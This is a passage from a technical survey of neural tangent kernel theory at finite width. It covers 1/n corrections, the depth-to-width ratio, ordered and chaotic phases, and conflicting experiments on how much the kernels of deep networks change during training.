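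This rule is a conjecture, though Dyer and Gur-Ari prove it for linear networks of any depth, for ReLU networks when all the inputs in the average are equal, and for networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation. They also tested it on networks with three hidden layers and widths from 128 to 8,192, with 1,000 initialisations at each width. For the average that controls the kernel's rate of change, the rule gives a power of −1, and the fitted powers of width were −0.98, −1.03 and −1.01 for linear, ReLU and tanh networks. For another average, the rule also gives −1, but the linear and ReLU networks both gave −2.01, so the rule is only an upper limit. *Asymptotics of Wide Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) extends the counting to convolutions, skip connections and pooling.

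The counting gives the powers of n but not the coefficients. Dyer and Gur-Ari find the coefficients by integrating the hierarchy, which yields explicit formulas for the order 1/n changes in the kernel and the outputs over time. Their plots for networks trained on 20 handwritten digits support these formulas. The formulas take as input the initial values of Θ̂, O_3 and O_4 for one network, so they correct that network's linearisation. Obtaining a corrected output distribution would also require averaging over initialisations.

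*Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams* (2025) calculates order 1/n corrections to the average kernels at initialisation. The corrections match sampled networks at widths of about 20 and above. For ReLU networks, the mean of the tangent kernel's diagonal entries needs no correction, although the entries still vary randomly from one network to another.

### Why a leading correction is not a bound

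In the two-layer linear network one can compare the order 1/n correction with the exact answer. If λ_0 = 2 and f_0 = 0, the final kernel is exactly 2√(1 + y²/n), and the leading correction replaces this with 2 + y²/n. For a label of 10 the two compare as follows:

| Width n | Exact final kernel | With the leading correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.098 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 2.83 | 3 |
| 10 | 6.63 | 12 |

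The correction is very accurate at a width of 1,000 and poor at 10, but the formula 2 + y²/n doesn't show at what width it becomes unreliable. If the initial output is larger than the label, the kernel shrinks during training, and the leading term understates the change.

A bound must hold at every width it covers, so it has to control the remainder as well as the leading term. Huang and Yau give such a bound, with unspecified constants. Dyer and Gur-Ari give computable coefficients but do not bound the remainder.

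### Depth relative to width

These expansions treat the depth L as fixed. Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, let it grow and show that for ReLU networks with σ_w² = 2 the important quantity is the ratio L/n. At initialisation, E[Θ̂_0(x, x)²]/E[Θ̂_0(x, x)]² lies within constant factors of e^(5L/n). If the layers have different widths, the sum of 1/n over the layers replaces L/n. The average relative change in the kernel from one training step on a single example contains the factor (L²/(nd))e^(5L/n). So if depth and width grow in proportion, the kernel stays random and can still change during training, however wide the network is.

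Constant factors leave a lot of room when the ratio is near 1. Seleznova and Kutyniok (2022), in *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit*, found the exact limit as depth and width grow together. With r = L/n and a fixed input dimension, it is

(e^(5r)/(2r)) (1 − (1 − e^(−4r))/(4r))

Subtracting 1 and taking the square root gives the standard deviation of a diagonal kernel entry relative to its mean:

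| L/n | Example | Relative standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10 layers of 10,000 units | 6% |
| 0.01 | 10 layers of 1,000 units | 19% |
| 0.1 | 10 layers of 100 units | 67% |
| 1 | 100 layers of 100 units | 740% |

Their general formula, which also accounts for the input dimension, agreed well with samples of 500 networks at widths of 100, 200 and 500. To keep this randomness at a given level, the width only has to grow in proportion to the depth L. Seleznova and Kutyniok (2020) point out in *Analyzing Finite Neural Networks* that the proof of Arora, Du and colleagues requires a width that grows like L⁶ log L.

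Only fluctuations that change the kernel's entries relative to each other affect the trained output, so these percentages are not errors in that output. If a particular draw multiplies the whole kernel matrix by 1.2, the linearised network trains 20% faster but reaches the same final function, because the factor cancels in Â_∞(x).

Multiplying the output by a large constant can keep the kernel fixed during training, as in lazy training, but Seleznova and Kutyniok note that it does not change the kernel's relative spread over initialisations. A deep network could therefore match its linearisation almost perfectly while its outputs, over many initialisations, were still far from Gaussian.

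The size of the initial weights also affects the kernel's relative spread. Gradients shrink as they pass back through the layers in the ordered phase and grow in the chaotic phase. The boundary between the phases, called the edge of chaos, is at σ_w² = 2 for ReLU networks. The 2022 theorem shows that below this value, the kernel's relative spread tends to zero even when depth and width grow together.

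That result depends on training the biases. In a ReLU network without biases, changing σ_w only multiplies the output by a constant, so it cannot affect the relative spread. In the theorem, the biases start at zero, but the kernel includes their gradients, which dominate it in the ordered phase.

### Conflicting results for deep networks during training

Whether the kernel of a deep network in the ordered phase also stays fixed during training is less clear. In their 2020 experiments, Seleznova and Kutyniok found that it changed little at any depth, while in the chaotic phase the change was large and grew with depth. Six years later, Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026), in *Deviations from the NTK Regime in CNNs under Joint Depth-Width Scaling*, found that the kernel's movement increased with depth in the ordered phase too. The two sets of experiments differ in several ways:

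| | 2020 experiments | 2026 experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | Fully connected, tanh and ReLU | Convolutional and fully connected, tanh |
| Width | 256 units | 16 to 256 channels, or 144 to 2,304 units |
| Training set | 128 handwritten digits | 2,048 photographs in two classes |
| Learning rate | 10⁻⁵ for every network | Set from each network's own initial kernel |
| End of training | Loss stops falling, or 10⁵ steps | Mean squared error of 0.1, or 10⁵ steps |
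| Quantity measured | Relative change in the kernel | Rotation of the kernel |

The rotation R is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the initial and final kernel matrices, treated as vectors, so it ignores any change in overall size. A rotation of R implies a relative change of at least √(1 − (1 − R)²), so even a rotation of 0.01 means the kernel changed by 14% or more. The difference in measurement therefore cannot explain the disagreement. Architecture does not explain it either, since the fully connected networks of Matveev and colleagues showed the same trend.

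Differences in how the networks were trained are a more likely explanation. The 2020 experiments used a single learning rate, which had to be small enough for the networks with the largest kernels, those in the chaotic phase. Ordered networks have smaller kernels, so they made less progress per step, and most of those with 20 layers never reached a low loss. A network that has learned little has had little chance to change its kernel. Each 2026 network had a learning rate suited to its own kernel and many more examples to fit, although the deepest ordered networks still failed to train. Neither paper varies these factors one at a time.

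The 2022 paper by Seleznova and Kutyniok fits this explanation. It proves that in the ordered phase the relative change from a single gradient step vanishes as depth and width grow together. But when they trained ReLU networks with 20 layers of 300 units on handwritten digits for up to 3,000 passes through the data, the kernel changed substantially even in the ordered phase. In these experiments its values tended to become larger for pairs of digits from the same class than for pairs from different classes. (They used the Adam optimiser, so this is not a test of plain gradient descent.)

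A kernel that is nearly deterministic at initialization may still change during training. In the convolutional networks of Matveev and colleagues with 256 channels, greater depth in the ordered phase increased the rotation tenfold but barely changed the initial spread.

### Convolutional networks

For convolutional networks, Matveev and colleagues used the number of channels C as the width and varied the depth L from 2 to 32 layers. At the edge of chaos, the initial spread of the kernel depended approximately on L/C alone once both L and C were large enough. In the chaotic phase, it also depended on C separately. For fully connected networks, the ratio of depth to width was enough to determine the spread in both cases. The rotation during training did not depend on L/C alone at the edge of chaos. These results cover one family of networks and one classification task, with three training runs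 per setting.

Even when L/C was small, the overall size of the convolutional kernels changed by an amount comparable to its initial value, although the kernels hardly rotated. In the 2019 paper, by contrast, a tanh convolutional network with three hidden layers of 512 channels stayed close to its linearisation. Lee and colleagues used 128 training examples instead of 2,048 and at least twice as many channels, both of which favour the linear description. They also compared outputs, which can agree better than kernels do. For example, if the whole kernel grows by the same factor during training, the network fits its labels sooner, but its final function need not change much.

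Other studies compare the accuracy of trained networks with that of their limiting kernels. Huang and Yau cite a gap of 5 to 6% in favour of convolutional networks and think the likely cause is that the kernel changes during training. Seleznova and Kutyniok list several more studies that found differences in performance, including the 2020 comparison of finite and infinite networks by Lee, Schoenholz and others.

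Accuracy can miss these deviations, because two models can classify equally well with quite different outputs. In experiments by Matveev and colleagues, the convolutional networks classified about 90% of test images correctly in almost every setting, however far their kernels had rotated.
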